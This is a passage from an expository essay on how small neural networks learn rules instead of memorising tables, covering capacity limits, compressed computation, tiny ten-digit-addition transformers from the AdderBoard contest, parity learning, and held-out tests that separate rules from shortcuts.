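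So the capacity argument can rule out a table of whole sums for any adder, but it can rule out a table of digit sums only for adders with fewer than about 240 parameters. If the table stores 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as one entry, and does the same for every other such pair, the limit drops to about 130.

### Room to memorise does not mean memorising

A network too small to hold a table cannot have memorised it, but training won't necessarily produce the table in a network that has room for it. Song and Ye tested this with division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, they trained on half of the table, which contained about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise that half. The smallest networks that got both the training half and the held-back half right had slightly fewer parameters, so gradient descent had found something more compact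 than a table of the training data.

Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to store the list, yet they generalised without memorising first. Song and Ye attribute this to speed. In their experiments, the time a network needed to memorise random labels rose exponentially with the share of its capacity that the labels filled. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A network with little spare capacity may therefore reach the general solution before it memorises the list. Grokking appeared consistently only in networks large enough to memorise quickly. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising and generalising take equally long predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly, but it was typically about 48% too high.

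Basareh and colleagues directly tested whether structure in the data saves parameters. In one of their datasets, every third fact followed from two others, as "a is the grandmother of c" follows from "a is the mother of b" and "b is the parent of c". With 360 or more facts, transformers learned these lists at a smaller width than lists of random facts. When the experimenters tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured lists needed the same width as the random ones. A network that fails to compress its data may therefore have had poor training settings. The experiment measured accuracy only on facts in the training list, so it does not show whether the networks could derive a missing fact.

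### Many interactions at once

The ingredient rule needs few parameters because one comparison serves all 780 pairs. Some tasks have no common type to compare and involve many separate interactions. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs and must report, for every pair, whether both are on. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. One neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x + y − 1), so the obvious solution takes 4,950 neurons.

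Hänni and colleagues asked in 2024 whether fewer neurons would be enough, and called the task the universal-AND problem. In the version given by Newgas (2025) in *Compressed Computation*, a single layer of d ReLU neurons receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s on at the same time. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must approximate the AND, even when d is much smaller than the number of pairs. Computing more functions than there are neurons, by having the functions share neurons, is known as computation in superposition. Newgas calls this compressed computation, and reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs already overlap in a shared set of dimensions.

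In Hänni and colleagues' solution, each weight is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. For any two inputs, a few neurons receive both, and the average of those neurons' outputs serves as the AND. Since only a few inputs are on at any time, other inputs rarely interfere with these neurons.

Newgas trained networks on the problem to see whether gradient descent finds the same solution. The main experiments used 100 inputs, 3 of them on, and 1,000 neurons. The neurons have about 101,000 parameters and the layer that reads out all the pairs has another 10 million, so these networks are not tiny. The trained weights were dense, meaning that every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron used two weight values, a small positive one such as 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and a larger negative one such as −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible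 pattern.

To see how this gives an AND, take any two inputs and sort the neurons by the weights they have for them. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, class C the negative weight for both, and classes B1 and B2 one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the neurons take these values:

| Neurons | Both inputs off | Only the second on | Only the first on | Both inputs on |
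|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. A different pair of inputs sorts the same neurons into different classes, so one set of neurons serves all 4,950 pairs. Other inputs that are on add noise, but each class has many neurons, so the noise largely averages out. By Newgas's approximate calculation, the error's variance is proportional to s²/d. In the sparse construction it is proportional to s/(√d × log² m), which is larger when few inputs are on. Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones.

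Using exactly two values seems to matter little. When Newgas froze the neurons at random weights and trained only the readout, the error grew by a constant factor and the pattern of readouts stayed similar. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of the experiments, the two values also became less distinct when the number of active inputs varied between examples. Hänni and colleagues had already described a dense random construction alongside their sparse one. The training runs also show that gradient descent tends to produce the dense kind, even when there are enough neurons to give every pair its own.

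When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, some networks used an additive solution instead of computing interactions, particularly if they had no more neurons than inputs. For each pair, they output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. This is a fair approximation of AND, since it gives 0.8 when both inputs are on and 0.4 when only one is.

A different weighted sum of the same four classes, 20/3 × (B1 + B2) − 40/3 × C, gives XOR, even though nobody trained the networks on XOR. Being able to read a synergy out of a network's neurons is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

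Sharing neurons doesn't overcome the capacity argument, because it saves far more neurons than parameters. Newgas quotes a result by Adler and Shavit that a network can compute k pairwise ANDs with about √k × log k neurons, but this takes about k × log² k parameters. If only certain pairs matter, the weights must also encode which ones. Specifying 100 arbitrary pairs out of 4,950 takes about 700 bits, or 350 parameters at 2 bits each, regardless of how the neurons are shared.

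### Codes for particular combinations

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that a trained network records a list of particular combinations by giving each one a code, which is a small set of neurons. In the paper's example, the AND of inputs 3 and 6 has the code "neurons 4 and 10". Both inputs connect to both neurons, and each neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1) on its own. Codes for different combinations may share neurons, as long as no two overlap much. The paper calls this feature channel coding.

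Adler and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas, such as a list of ANDs of which at least one must hold. They then looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or close to zero. The codes appeared in the weights much more often than chance would produce, and in several small networks they were enough to recover the formula. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit codes with little overlap and their accuracy broke down, apparently because they had no other method to use. Newgas found dense weights where Adler and colleagues found compact codes. The tasks may explain the difference, since Newgas's network had to report all possible pairs, while Adler and colleagues' networks gave a single answer that depended on a few chosen combinations.

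A list that looks arbitrary may have structure that a network can use. In a smaller example, a network must recognise eight famous athletes from a first name and a last name, and reject mixtures such as "Babe Jordan". The full table has 8 × 8 = 64 cells. One solution gives each athlete a three-digit binary code and assigns two neurons to each digit position, one for 0 and one for 1. A neuron is active only if the codes for both names have its value in that position. A correct pair therefore activates three neurons, and a wrong pair at most two. This method needs six neurons for eight athletes and twelve for 64 athletes.

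Another solution uses two neurons for any number of athletes. It gives each first name a different number and the matching last name the negative of that number. "Babe" could be 1 and "Ruth" −1, "Peyton" 2 and "Manning" −2. The neurons add the two names' numbers and compute ReLU(sum) and ReLU(−sum). Both outputs are 0 for a famous pair, and one is positive for any other pair. Apart from the signs, this is the same calculation as |a − b| in the ingredient network. A six-neuron network with a little over 100 parameters, trained on the eight names, used a mixture of the two methods.

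Both methods depend on each name belonging to only one athlete. There are 40,320 ways to match eight first names with eight last names, so specifying the matching takes only 15.3 bits, not the 64 that a count of cells would suggest. Applying the capacity argument to the cells would therefore be a mistake, because a network with too few parameters for 64 separate answers could still have memorised all eight names without learning anything that applies to a ninth.

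### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of compressed computation, a trained network that seemed for a time to be a particularly clear example of computation in superposition. It had 100 inputs, nearly all of them 0 at any time, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A direct connection supplied the x, so the network's 50 neurons only had to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

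If each of its 50 neurons served only one function, a network could compute 50 of the 100 functions exactly and ignore the other 50. An active input is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike, which suggested that its 50 neurons were computing 100 functions.

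Other researchers traced the advantage to the direct connection. The model represented its inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions were not quite perpendicular, so each input leaked slightly into the outputs of the others. The leakage amounts to a fixed table of small numbers, the mixing matrix, and the neurons could lower the error by correcting for it. The researchers rebuilt the task with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, about 10,000 weights, so that they could change the mixing matrix freely. Without mixing, the trained network's error was no lower than 0.083. With a weak mixing matrix, the error fell almost in proportion to the matrix's strength. When they moved a network trained with mixing to a task without it, the error immediately rose to 0.083 or above. The network had learned a shortcut, a regularity in its training targets unrelated to the intended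 functions.

A later experiment did produce computation in superposition with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. It left out the direct connection, and with it the mixing matrix, and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. A higher exponent gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ both add up to 1 when squared, but with fourth powers the four smaller errors add up to only ¼. Under the squared loss, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the others. Under the fourth power, and every other exponent above 2 that the experimenters tried, it computed all 100 about equally well, though each output was somewhat too small.

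In this network, each input has a code of five to seven neurons, much as in feature channel coding, and the output layer reads the code back. To test this, the experimenters took the neuron values that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's code. In every case, the network's largest output was then the one for the other input. A simplified copy with the same codes, but with three adjustable numbers in place of the individual weights, had a loss 13% higher than the original.

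This shows that training can find computation in superposition in a network of 10,000 parameters, given a loss that discourages large errors. It is less relevant to rules about combinations, because each of the 100 functions depends on a single input, so the interaction contrast between any two inputs is zero. Superposition also saves only neurons here, since a network with 100 neurons, one for each function, could compute the functions exactly with 200 nonzero weights.

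## Whether training finds the rule: ten-digit addition and other minimum-size studies

A network large enough to represent a rule may still never learn it, because gradient descent starts from random weights and may not reach ones that work. Showing that a network can represent a rule only requires writing down a set of weights that works, as with the 46 parameters for the ingredients. For ten-digit addition, people have worked hard to find both the smallest network that works at all and the smallest that learns to add through training.

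### The AdderBoard challenge

Papailiopoulos asked two coding assistants to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced the 6,080-parameter network, and Codex, OpenAI's assistant, produced one with 1,644 parameters. AdderBoard, the public contest that followed, kept the 99% threshold. Its test script runs 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, such as sums with the longest possible chains of carries.

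An entry must contain attention and produce the answer one digit at a time, with each new digit becoming part of the input for the next. The code around the network must be generic, so that other weights could make the same code do a different task. Code that pairs up digits or passes a carry along would be solving the problem itself. The contest counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and it does not count fixed position codes. Trained and hand-coded networks have separate lists. These are some of the trained entries as of April 2026:

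| Parameters | Accuracy | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 100% | Two layers, 16 numbers per position |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | One layer, with each pair of digits as a single symbol |
| 777 | 99.69% | Seven numbers per position, one table for input and output digits |
| 311 | 99.999% | Four numbers per position, large matrices split into thin ones |
| 122 | 99.95% | Three numbers per position, fixed position codes |
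| 62 | 100% | Digits on an arc, several matrices shared |

Several entrants reported a cliff near 800 parameters, where accuracy fell sharply. Others soon trained accurate models below that size, mostly by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. A 7 × 14 matrix has 98 weights, while a 7 × 3 and a 3 × 14 matrix have 63 in total, and their product can often do the same job. The cliff was therefore a limit of the designs and training methods of the time. Likewise, any minimum size found by training is only the smallest that anyone has managed so far.

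The best hand-coded entry in April had 10 parameters. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI research agent has since built a 5-parameter transformer that passes all 10,010 tests, and that this cost about $4 in model usage. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is included.

### How a 57-parameter network adds

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, slightly fewer than the April leader. Zarechnev reports that it scored perfectly on the contest's own test script, but the April leaderboard includes only an earlier version with 67 parameters. The write-up is self-published and names the AI system Claude as co-author. Zarechnev, who posts the code as evindor, calls it a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

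The network has one layer. Both numbers enter with the units digit first, and the answer comes out in the same order. Each position in the sequence holds five values, two for the digit and three for its place.

1. **Digits.** The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, and three parameters set the radius, the starting angle and the step from one digit to the next. After training, the radius was 11.07 and the step about 7.7°, so the digits from 0 to 9 span 69.3°. An ordinary table would need 20 parameters.
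2. **Places.** A fixed spiral supplies the place codes. The tens digits of both inputs and of the answer share one code, and likewise for every other place.
3. **Attention.** Queries and keys depend only on the place codes, so the network can find matching digits whatever their values. Twelve parameters produce both the queries and the keys. One more rotates the queries by an angle, 28° after training. Without it, position i would give position j the same score that j gives i. The network produces each digit from the position before it, so it has to look one place ahead, and symmetric scores make that hard to do without also looking one place back.
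4. **Mixing.** Attention returns a mixture of the digits it finds. On such a short arc, the point halfway between 3 and 8 lies close to the point halfway between 5 and 6, so the mixture can stand for the sum of the digits. The next matrix passes on a single number from it.
5. **Carries.** Two neurons apply thresholds to the result and detect carries. With only one neuron, training stalled at about 60% of digits correct.
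6. **Output.** The network compares its result with the ten points on the arc, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

Zarechnev gives two accounts of where the carry comes from. In one, the network predicts carries from the input digits, and in the other it uses the answer produced so far. The second method is simple when the network writes the units digit first. Let x and y be the input digits at one place, z the answer digit there, and c the carry coming in. Then x + y + c equals z, plus 10 if a carry goes out. So x + y − z is 9 or 10 if a carry goes out and 0 or −1 if not. For 7 + 5 with the answer digit 2, it is 10. A network that makes this comparison doesn't have to follow a chain of carries, because the previous answer digit already reflects any carry from earlier places.

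### Training on carries

The network learned addition by grokking. During the first 20,000 steps of a typical run, it got 50–70% of individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Then the share of correct sums rose from 0 to over 90% within a few thousand steps. For the 57-parameter network, this rise happened around step 44,000 of 60,000, and the whole run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

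How often training succeeds depends heavily on the examples. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs do. Five such places in a row, starting from a given place, occur in about one random sum in 100,000, so a training set of random sums contains few long carries.

Zarechnev's earlier recipe made 30% of the examples rich in carries and removed them once accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the recipe restored those examples, and the cycle repeated. About one in ten random starting points (seeds) produced a working 75-parameter network. The new recipe starts with 80% carry-rich examples and reduces the share on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With it, a 74-parameter network succeeded from all three seeds tried. That is a small sample, and for the 57-parameter network Zarechnev gives only one seed known to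 work and no success rate.

Even so, this is good evidence that a network can be able to represent a rule and still fail to learn it. The networks with 75 and 74 parameters are nearly identical, and working weights existed for both, so most of the failures under the old recipe were due to training rather than size.

### The gap between hand-coded and trained networks

Zarechnev calculates that learning takes 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coding, based on 57 parameters for the trained model and 40 for a hand-coded adder. The baseline was three hand-coded adders with 36 to 40 parameters. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter entry in April and 11.4 against Ganesan's 5 parameters.

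Much of this movement comes from how people count parameters. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the design of a hand-coded adder that has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts, or 36 if entries that only copy a value are excluded. Its designer lists other conventions that would give 28, 22 or 12. *TinyAdder*, the code for this design, includes a 9-parameter version that its author says is "pushing the rules".

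The 36-parameter network also uses a different algorithm. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from each digit to the next, so a weighted sum of the digits gives the whole number. The network adds the two numbers in a single value and reads off the digits from the left, so it never has to handle carries separately. For 276 + 158, the total is 434, which contains 4 hundreds, so the first digit is 4. The remaining 34 contains 3 tens, so the next digit is 3, and the 4 left over is the last digit. The value needs 11 digits of precision, but the usual 32-bit numbers hold only about seven, so the design uses 64-bit numbers. Its designer doubts that training could find these weights, partly because the very large scores would probably make training unstable.

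The ratio compares two different methods under counting rules that favour clever designers, so it does not measure how many extra parameters gradient descent needs to learn a given method.

### How much of the rule is in the architecture

One can object that the designers of these networks put in most of the rule themselves, through choices that don't add to the parameter count. In *MicroAdder*, the fixed place codes line up matching digits. The arc puts the digits in numerical order at equal distances, so the network doesn't have to learn that 7 lies between 6 and 8. One matrix of 10 weights does three jobs because Zarechnev noticed that all three work with the same part of the data.

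A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm uses a stricter count that also includes frozen weights and stored constants, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. *MicroAdder* has ten frozen numbers, four for the spiral and six set to zero, which bring its total to 67. Separate copies of every shared matrix would add 41, and an ordinary digit table another 17, for a total of 125. This is still slightly below the about 130 parameters needed to store a table of single-digit sums at the highest measured storage density, so generous counting alone does not explain the result.

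Some of the design also came from training. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter network and reduced it in twelve steps, often after inspecting the trained weights. An earlier version could place the digits on any ellipse, and training produced one whose axes differed by only 0.5%, so Zarechnev fixed it as a circle. Training also brought the radius of the place spiral to 3.56 before Zarechnev fixed it at 3.5. Zarechnev had already decided, however, that digits should lie on a curve and places on a spiral.

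The same restrictions did not work at every model size. Normalisation weights rescale the numbers at each position. Sharing one set of these weights across the network limited accuracy to 61.5% in a 170-parameter version but did no harm in a 74-parameter version, which had five numbers at each position instead of six. Zarechnev had to test every restriction again at each size.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* goes further, replacing attention with a layer that combines only neighbouring positions. That layer's trained weights were in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, which matches place value. Liu admits that the design may be too closely fitted to addition, and that a version looking back only three places could pass the 99% test while failing on longer carries. Liu estimates that a recurrent network, which processes one place at a time and can keep the carry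 in a neuron, would probably need fewer than ten parameters. So the number of parameters needed to "learn addition" depends on how much of the procedure the architecture already performs.

I think the objection is partly right. *MicroAdder* learned the spacing of the digits, where to look and when to carry, but only within a layout that suits addition. The 6,080-parameter network had less of this help, but it had enough room for several copies of the single-digit table.

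### Tasks that help each other

The choice of training examples can lower the minimum network size even when the architecture stays the same. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on nested expressions with up to three numbers per operation. The operations included maximum, minimum, median, and addition and multiplication modulo a number n. Each network wrote out its intermediate steps. For n = 10, an example is "add(9, add(3, 4))", then "add(9, 7)", then "6". Every test expression contained a triple of numbers that never occurred in training.

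Judging by their layer sizes, the networks had from around a thousand to about 1.6 million parameters, and many were not tiny. For each task or mixture of tasks, Both and colleagues fitted a curve of accuracy against size and defined the minimum size as the point where accuracy reached 80% of its final level.

| Target task | Trained together with | Reduction in minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, n not prime | Multiplication | 3.6 times |
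| Multiplication | Maximum | 3.3 times, including prime n |
| Addition | Alternating addition and subtraction | None |
| Addition, n prime | Multiplication | None (0.85 times) |
| Multiplication, n prime | Maximum and addition | None (0.77 times, so a larger network) |

Training on tasks in sequence gave the largest reduction in network size. Networks first trained on the maximum and median tasks learned addition at a seventh of the usual size.

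Both and colleagues attribute the pattern to the properties of numbers that each task reveals. Finding a maximum requires the order of the numbers. Multiplication modulo 20 rewards separating even and odd numbers, since an even number times anything is even. Such structure appeared in the embeddings of the jointly trained networks before their accuracy on addition rose. A prime modulus has no divisor like 2 to produce this kind of separation. The alternating task looks similar to addition, but its embeddings have a different structure, and both structures faded in joint training.

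To test this explanation, the experimenters shuffled the answers in the addition table, so that knowing the order or parity of the numbers no longer helped. Joint training with maximum and median then hurt performance, and the networks never learned the shuffled table properly. Networks trained on the shuffled table alone did learn it, with slightly fewer parameters than networks needed to learn real addition alone. This suggests that the networks trained only on real addition had stored the addition table too. Success on unseen triples does not rule that out, because a network can add three numbers by using a stored table of pairs twice.

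A second set of tasks involved rearrangements of six objects in two groups of three. The full task was to combine two rearrangements, and the easier tasks did this for one group at a time. Both and colleagues report that adding the easier tasks made the required network five to six times smaller. But the same paper also says that networks passed 90% accuracy at 1,100 parameters with the easier tasks and 1,900 without them, a factor of only about 1.7. The easier tasks therefore seem to reduce the required size, but it is unclear by how much.

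### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity over many inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of the relevant ones are 1, is an extreme case of a rule that small networks can represent but gradient descent can hardly find. A recurrent network can compute it with 8 parameters, because two neurons can hold the parity so far and compare it with each new digit, just as the ingredient network compares two types. A network that receives 30 digits at once needs 30 neurons and about 960 parameters. With s as the sum of the relevant digits, it computes

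ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

which is 0 for every even s and 1 for every odd one.

The difficulty is finding which digits are relevant. The correct answer, y, is +1 for odd and −1 for even. For a squared loss, the gradient for one weight has a part that doesn't depend on y and a part proportional to the average of y × g, where g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second part carries information about the relevant digits.

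The parities of two different candidate sets of relevant digits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. If there are N candidate sets and g has an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all N parities add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is no larger than about 1/√N.

There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 digits out of 30, which gives a correlation of about 1/64. Gradient training can detect a correlation of that size, and Pearce and colleagues trained a network on this task. For 15 digits out of 30, there are about 155 million choices, so the correlation drops to about 1/12,500. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so each step would need well over a hundred million examples to distinguish the signal from noise. Adding parameters doesn't remove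 the problem, because the limit applies to each weight separately. However, the argument covers a typical hidden set, and someone who knows the relevant digits can start the network close to the solution.

Intermediate answers also remove the difficulty. If the training examples show the parity after each relevant digit, every step is an XOR of two known values. Addition with the units digit first has this advantage because each answer digit reveals the carry needed for the next. Both and colleagues found the same with nested expressions, which even transformers with more than 10 million parameters failed to learn without written steps.

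Addition modulo 20 resembles parity in that knowing one of the two numbers tells us nothing about the sum. Products are easier to predict, because an even factor guarantees an even product and 72 of the 400 products are 0. Both and colleagues suspect that this unevenness lets a network learn the common cases first, which would explain why multiplication is easier to learn and why it helps with addition.

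### A 280-parameter network that evaluates formulas

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built nearly the whole procedure into the architecture and left training to fill in the details. Their network evaluates logical formulas such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)). It solves all the innermost brackets at once, puts the results in their place, and repeats:

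- The network counts +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. The running total shows how deeply each symbol is nested, and the network marks the deepest parts, here (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0).
- Within each marked part, attention collects the operator and its inputs in one place.
- A small layer of neurons turns this collection into a result. Both parts become 1, and the formula is now (1 AND 1).
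- A second pass gives 1. No brackets remain, so the network stops.

Ito and colleagues first set the bracket counts and attention weights by hand and trained only the layer of neurons, using a table of single operations. They proved this version correct for formulas of any depth. Then they trained the same architecture from random weights on formulas with one or two levels of nesting. This time the network had to learn which symbols count as +1, −1 or 0, how to match operators with their inputs through attention, and the result of each single operation.

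Everything else was fixed: the running total, the choice of the deepest part, the separation of one bracket from another, the replacement step and the stopping rule. The network also rounded its values to whole numbers after each pass, which keeps small errors from building up. The training examples even specified where the answer should appear.

Of the 280 parameters, 217 belong to the layer of neurons, which learns a table of only eight cases (three each for AND and OR, since order doesn't matter, and two for NOT). A version for arithmetic modulo 10 has 924 parameters, and one for operations on lists of digits, such as maximum and median, has 4,416. Training succeeded with 9 of 10 seeds for logic, all 10 for arithmetic and 9 for lists. The successful networks made no errors on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30, and some of these problems were more than 41,000 symbols long.

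Other networks were trained the same way on the same bracketed formulas. Transformers that also repeat one layer, but with ordinary attention, could fit the logical formulas they trained on. At depth 3 they scored between 50% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%, even though the experimenters told them how many passes to make. On the list task, a recursive network with 521,611 parameters fell from 67% at depth 3 to 17% at depth 10. These comparisons suggest that the ability to handle greater depth comes from the fixed parts.

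The trained network applies a compositional rule to combinations far beyond its training examples. Gradient descent found the table of single operations and the role of brackets, but the designers built in the rule of working from the inside out. The design also requires complete brackets and, as Ito and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly support long addition with carries. It can compute the parity of any number of digits if parity is written as a bracketed formula, since x XOR y is ((x OR y) AND (NOT (x AND y))). But writing that formula requires choosing the relevant digits, which is the part that is so hard to learn by gradient descent.

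## Telling a rule from a shortcut by testing unseen combinations

A shortcut is a procedure that gets the right answers on the training distribution (the range of inputs the training examples are drawn from, and how often each occurs) by using a regularity other than the intended rule. It fails on inputs where the shortcut and the rule give different answers. A test set drawn from the training distribution won't reveal a shortcut, because the network answers those new examples correctly too. The test has to include combinations chosen to differ from the training examples.

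### What each test excludes

Researchers mainly use four tests. They hold out random combinations, hold out a whole block of related ones, give the network longer inputs than it trained on, or change how often each kind of input occurs. The table shows how the three procedures for the 40 ingredients would score on three of these tests. The additive model described earlier is wrong only on pairs of type-1 ingredients, and the lookup table guesses on any pair it has not stored.

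| Test | Lookup table | Additive model | Hidden-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered frequencies: pairs of two type-1 ingredients are 1% of training examples, but the test uses all 780 pairs equally | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random held-out pairs: 180 of the 780 | about 50% | about 76% | 100% |
| Withheld block: all 45 pairs among ten of the type-1 ingredients | about 50% | 0% | 100% |

Altering how often pairs occur still leaves every pair in the training set, so the lookup table contains every answer. The additive model gets 99% of the training examples right, but its accuracy drops to 76% when type-1 pairs are as common as the others.

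In the other two tests, a purely additive network would already make errors on its training pairs. The hybrid of an additive model and a stored list of exceptions is harder to detect because it fits every training pair. On unseen pairs, it behaves like the additive model.

The ingredient network takes only two inputs, so it can't be tested on longer sequences. For tasks such as addition, though, inputs longer than those in training are the most demanding test. A network can't pass it by storing a table of whole inputs or by using a procedure that looks back only a fixed distance. The 280-parameter network for logical formulas passed such a test when it handled thirty levels of brackets after training on two.

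Passing a test with altered frequencies rules out the fewest shortcuts. Random held-out pairs rule out more, then a well-chosen block, then longer inputs. But a failure is harder to interpret on the more demanding tests. A network may fail on longer inputs only because its codes for the extra positions were never trained. It may fail on a withheld block because the remaining data no longer determine the answers. If the block had contained all 190 pairs of type-1 ingredients, an OR of the types would also fit the training set, so a score of 0% on the block would not count against the network.

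### Thirty-nine pairs fix the other 741

If we already know that ingredients react exactly when their types differ, 39 pairs are enough to determine the other 741 answers, provided a chain of known pairs connects any ingredient to any other. We can call salt type 0 because swapping the two types changes no answers. An ingredient paired with salt has type 1 if the two react and type 0 if they don't. As we follow the chains from salt, each new pair determines one more ingredient's type in the same way, so after 39 pairs all 40 have a type.

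With only 38 known pairs, the ingredients fall into at least two groups with no known pair between them. Swapping the type of every ingredient in one group would leave every known answer unchanged but reverse the answer for every pair with one ingredient in that group and one outside it.

For the same reason, a network cannot infer the type of an ingredient that never occurred in training, whatever rule it has learned. If saffron is new, the training data are the same whether its type is 0 or 1, so any answer about it is a guess. A single training pair with saffron would determine its type.

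A network can fit the 39 answers without using the rule, because an additive model can fit them too. Salt can have any score, and each new ingredient along the chain can then have a score high enough for a reaction with the previous one or low enough for none. Only the network's answers on the other 741 pairs can show which procedure it has learned.

### A carry shortcut that passes a 99% test

In ten-digit addition, a network can use a shortcut and still pass a test made up almost entirely of unseen combinations. There are 10²⁰ possible problems, so almost every random test problem is new to the network. Suppose a network works out each carry by looking back only three digits, and writes no carry if those digits don't determine it. The error rates below were calculated for this example, not taken from published measurements, and assume that all digits are equally likely.

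The network errs when a carry starts more than three places to the right of the digit being computed. A carry starts where the two digits add up to 10 or more, which has a probability of 0.45. It must then pass through three places in a row where the digits add up to exactly 9, each with a probability of 0.1. In 9,995 + 5, the carry starts at the units and passes through the tens, hundreds and thousands. The network can't determine from those last three places whether there is a carry into the ten-thousands place, so it writes 0 there instead of 1 and gives the answer as 0 instead of 10,000.

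Such a chain can start at any of the seven lowest places in a ten-digit sum, so the share of wrong answers is about

7 × 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.00315

or roughly 0.3%. This network would comfortably pass a 99% test. For a network that looks back w digits, the share is about (10 − w) × 0.45 × 0.1ʷ.

| Digits looked back | Random sums wrong | Expected errors in 10,000 sums | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
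| 2 | 3.6% | 360 | practically none |
| 3 | 0.32% | 32 | practically none |
| 4 | 0.027% | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.0023% | 0.2 | 80% |

A perfect score on 10,000 random sums, which some AdderBoard entries achieved, thus excludes a three-digit shortcut but hardly counts against a five-digit one. The contest's ten edge cases include the longest carries and are much better evidence on this point, although a network could fail all ten and still score above 99% on the whole test. Using longer numbers helps a little, since the three-digit network would err on about 4% of random sums of 100-digit numbers. The same network would get every sum wrong on a test made up only of sums whose carries pass through three or more places, and a few dozen such sums would be enough to expose it. Tests must therefore target the cases where the rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers, so someone has to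 think of the shortcut first.

### Which unseen combinations are within reach

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out what kernel models can do with unseen combinations. These simple models compute a fixed set of features from the input, and training adjusts only the final weights. Very wide networks and networks that start with large weights behave approximately like kernel models, because their inner weights hardly change during training. The theory also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many elements they share.

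For a training pair, the model's output is then

f(a, b) = s₁(a) + s₂(b) + m(a, b)

where m is a memorised correction for that pair. An unseen pair has no such correction, which leaves the sum of two scores. A kernel model can fit any training set, but on unseen pairs it is always additive, just like the hybrid for the ingredients. The hidden-type rule is out of its reach however many pairs it trains on. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this for "transitive equivalence", the task of inferring that A and C belong together because A goes with B and B with C, and note that XOR of hidden types has the same structure.

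Networks whose inner weights do change can overcome this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks on transitive equivalence and found that those with large starting weights failed on unseen pairs, as the theory predicts, while those with small starting weights generalised correctly. In the networks that generalised, each neuron had the same weight for all equivalent items, so a neuron that responded to the pairs A–B and B–C also responded to A–C, which had never occurred in training.

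Even when addition is the right rule, a kernel model can get unseen sums wrong. In one example, the elements stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the training set contains every pair that includes a 0. The memorised correction accounts for part of each training answer. It is missing for unseen pairs, so their predictions shrink to two thirds of the true sum, and the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. A test that counts only exact answers would fail the model, although it has the right scores up to a constant factor. Image networks that added the values of two pictured digits showed a similar shrinkage.

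Withholding a block can also create a shortcut. In another of their tasks, a context symbol determines which of two features decides the answer. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2, so there are 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 inputs. The hardest test withholds all 18 inputs where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining 54, the answer is category 1 two thirds of the time when the first feature decides, and category 2 two thirds of the time when the second does. Guessing from the context alone can therefore get two thirds of the training inputs right, but the same guesses are wrong for every withheld input.

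The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on this block, depending on their features. Three types of image network did worse than chance on it, but better than chance on smaller blocks. With eight inputs withheld, the context alone predicts only 9 in 16 training answers. A score far below chance is useful evidence because a network that was guessing would not be wrong so consistently.

### Two regularities in one training set

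In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, designed a test in which two solutions fit the training data equally well. The input contains a number x followed by two symbols, each of which stands for an operation:

- 1 adds 5
- 2 adds 1
- 3 subtracts 2
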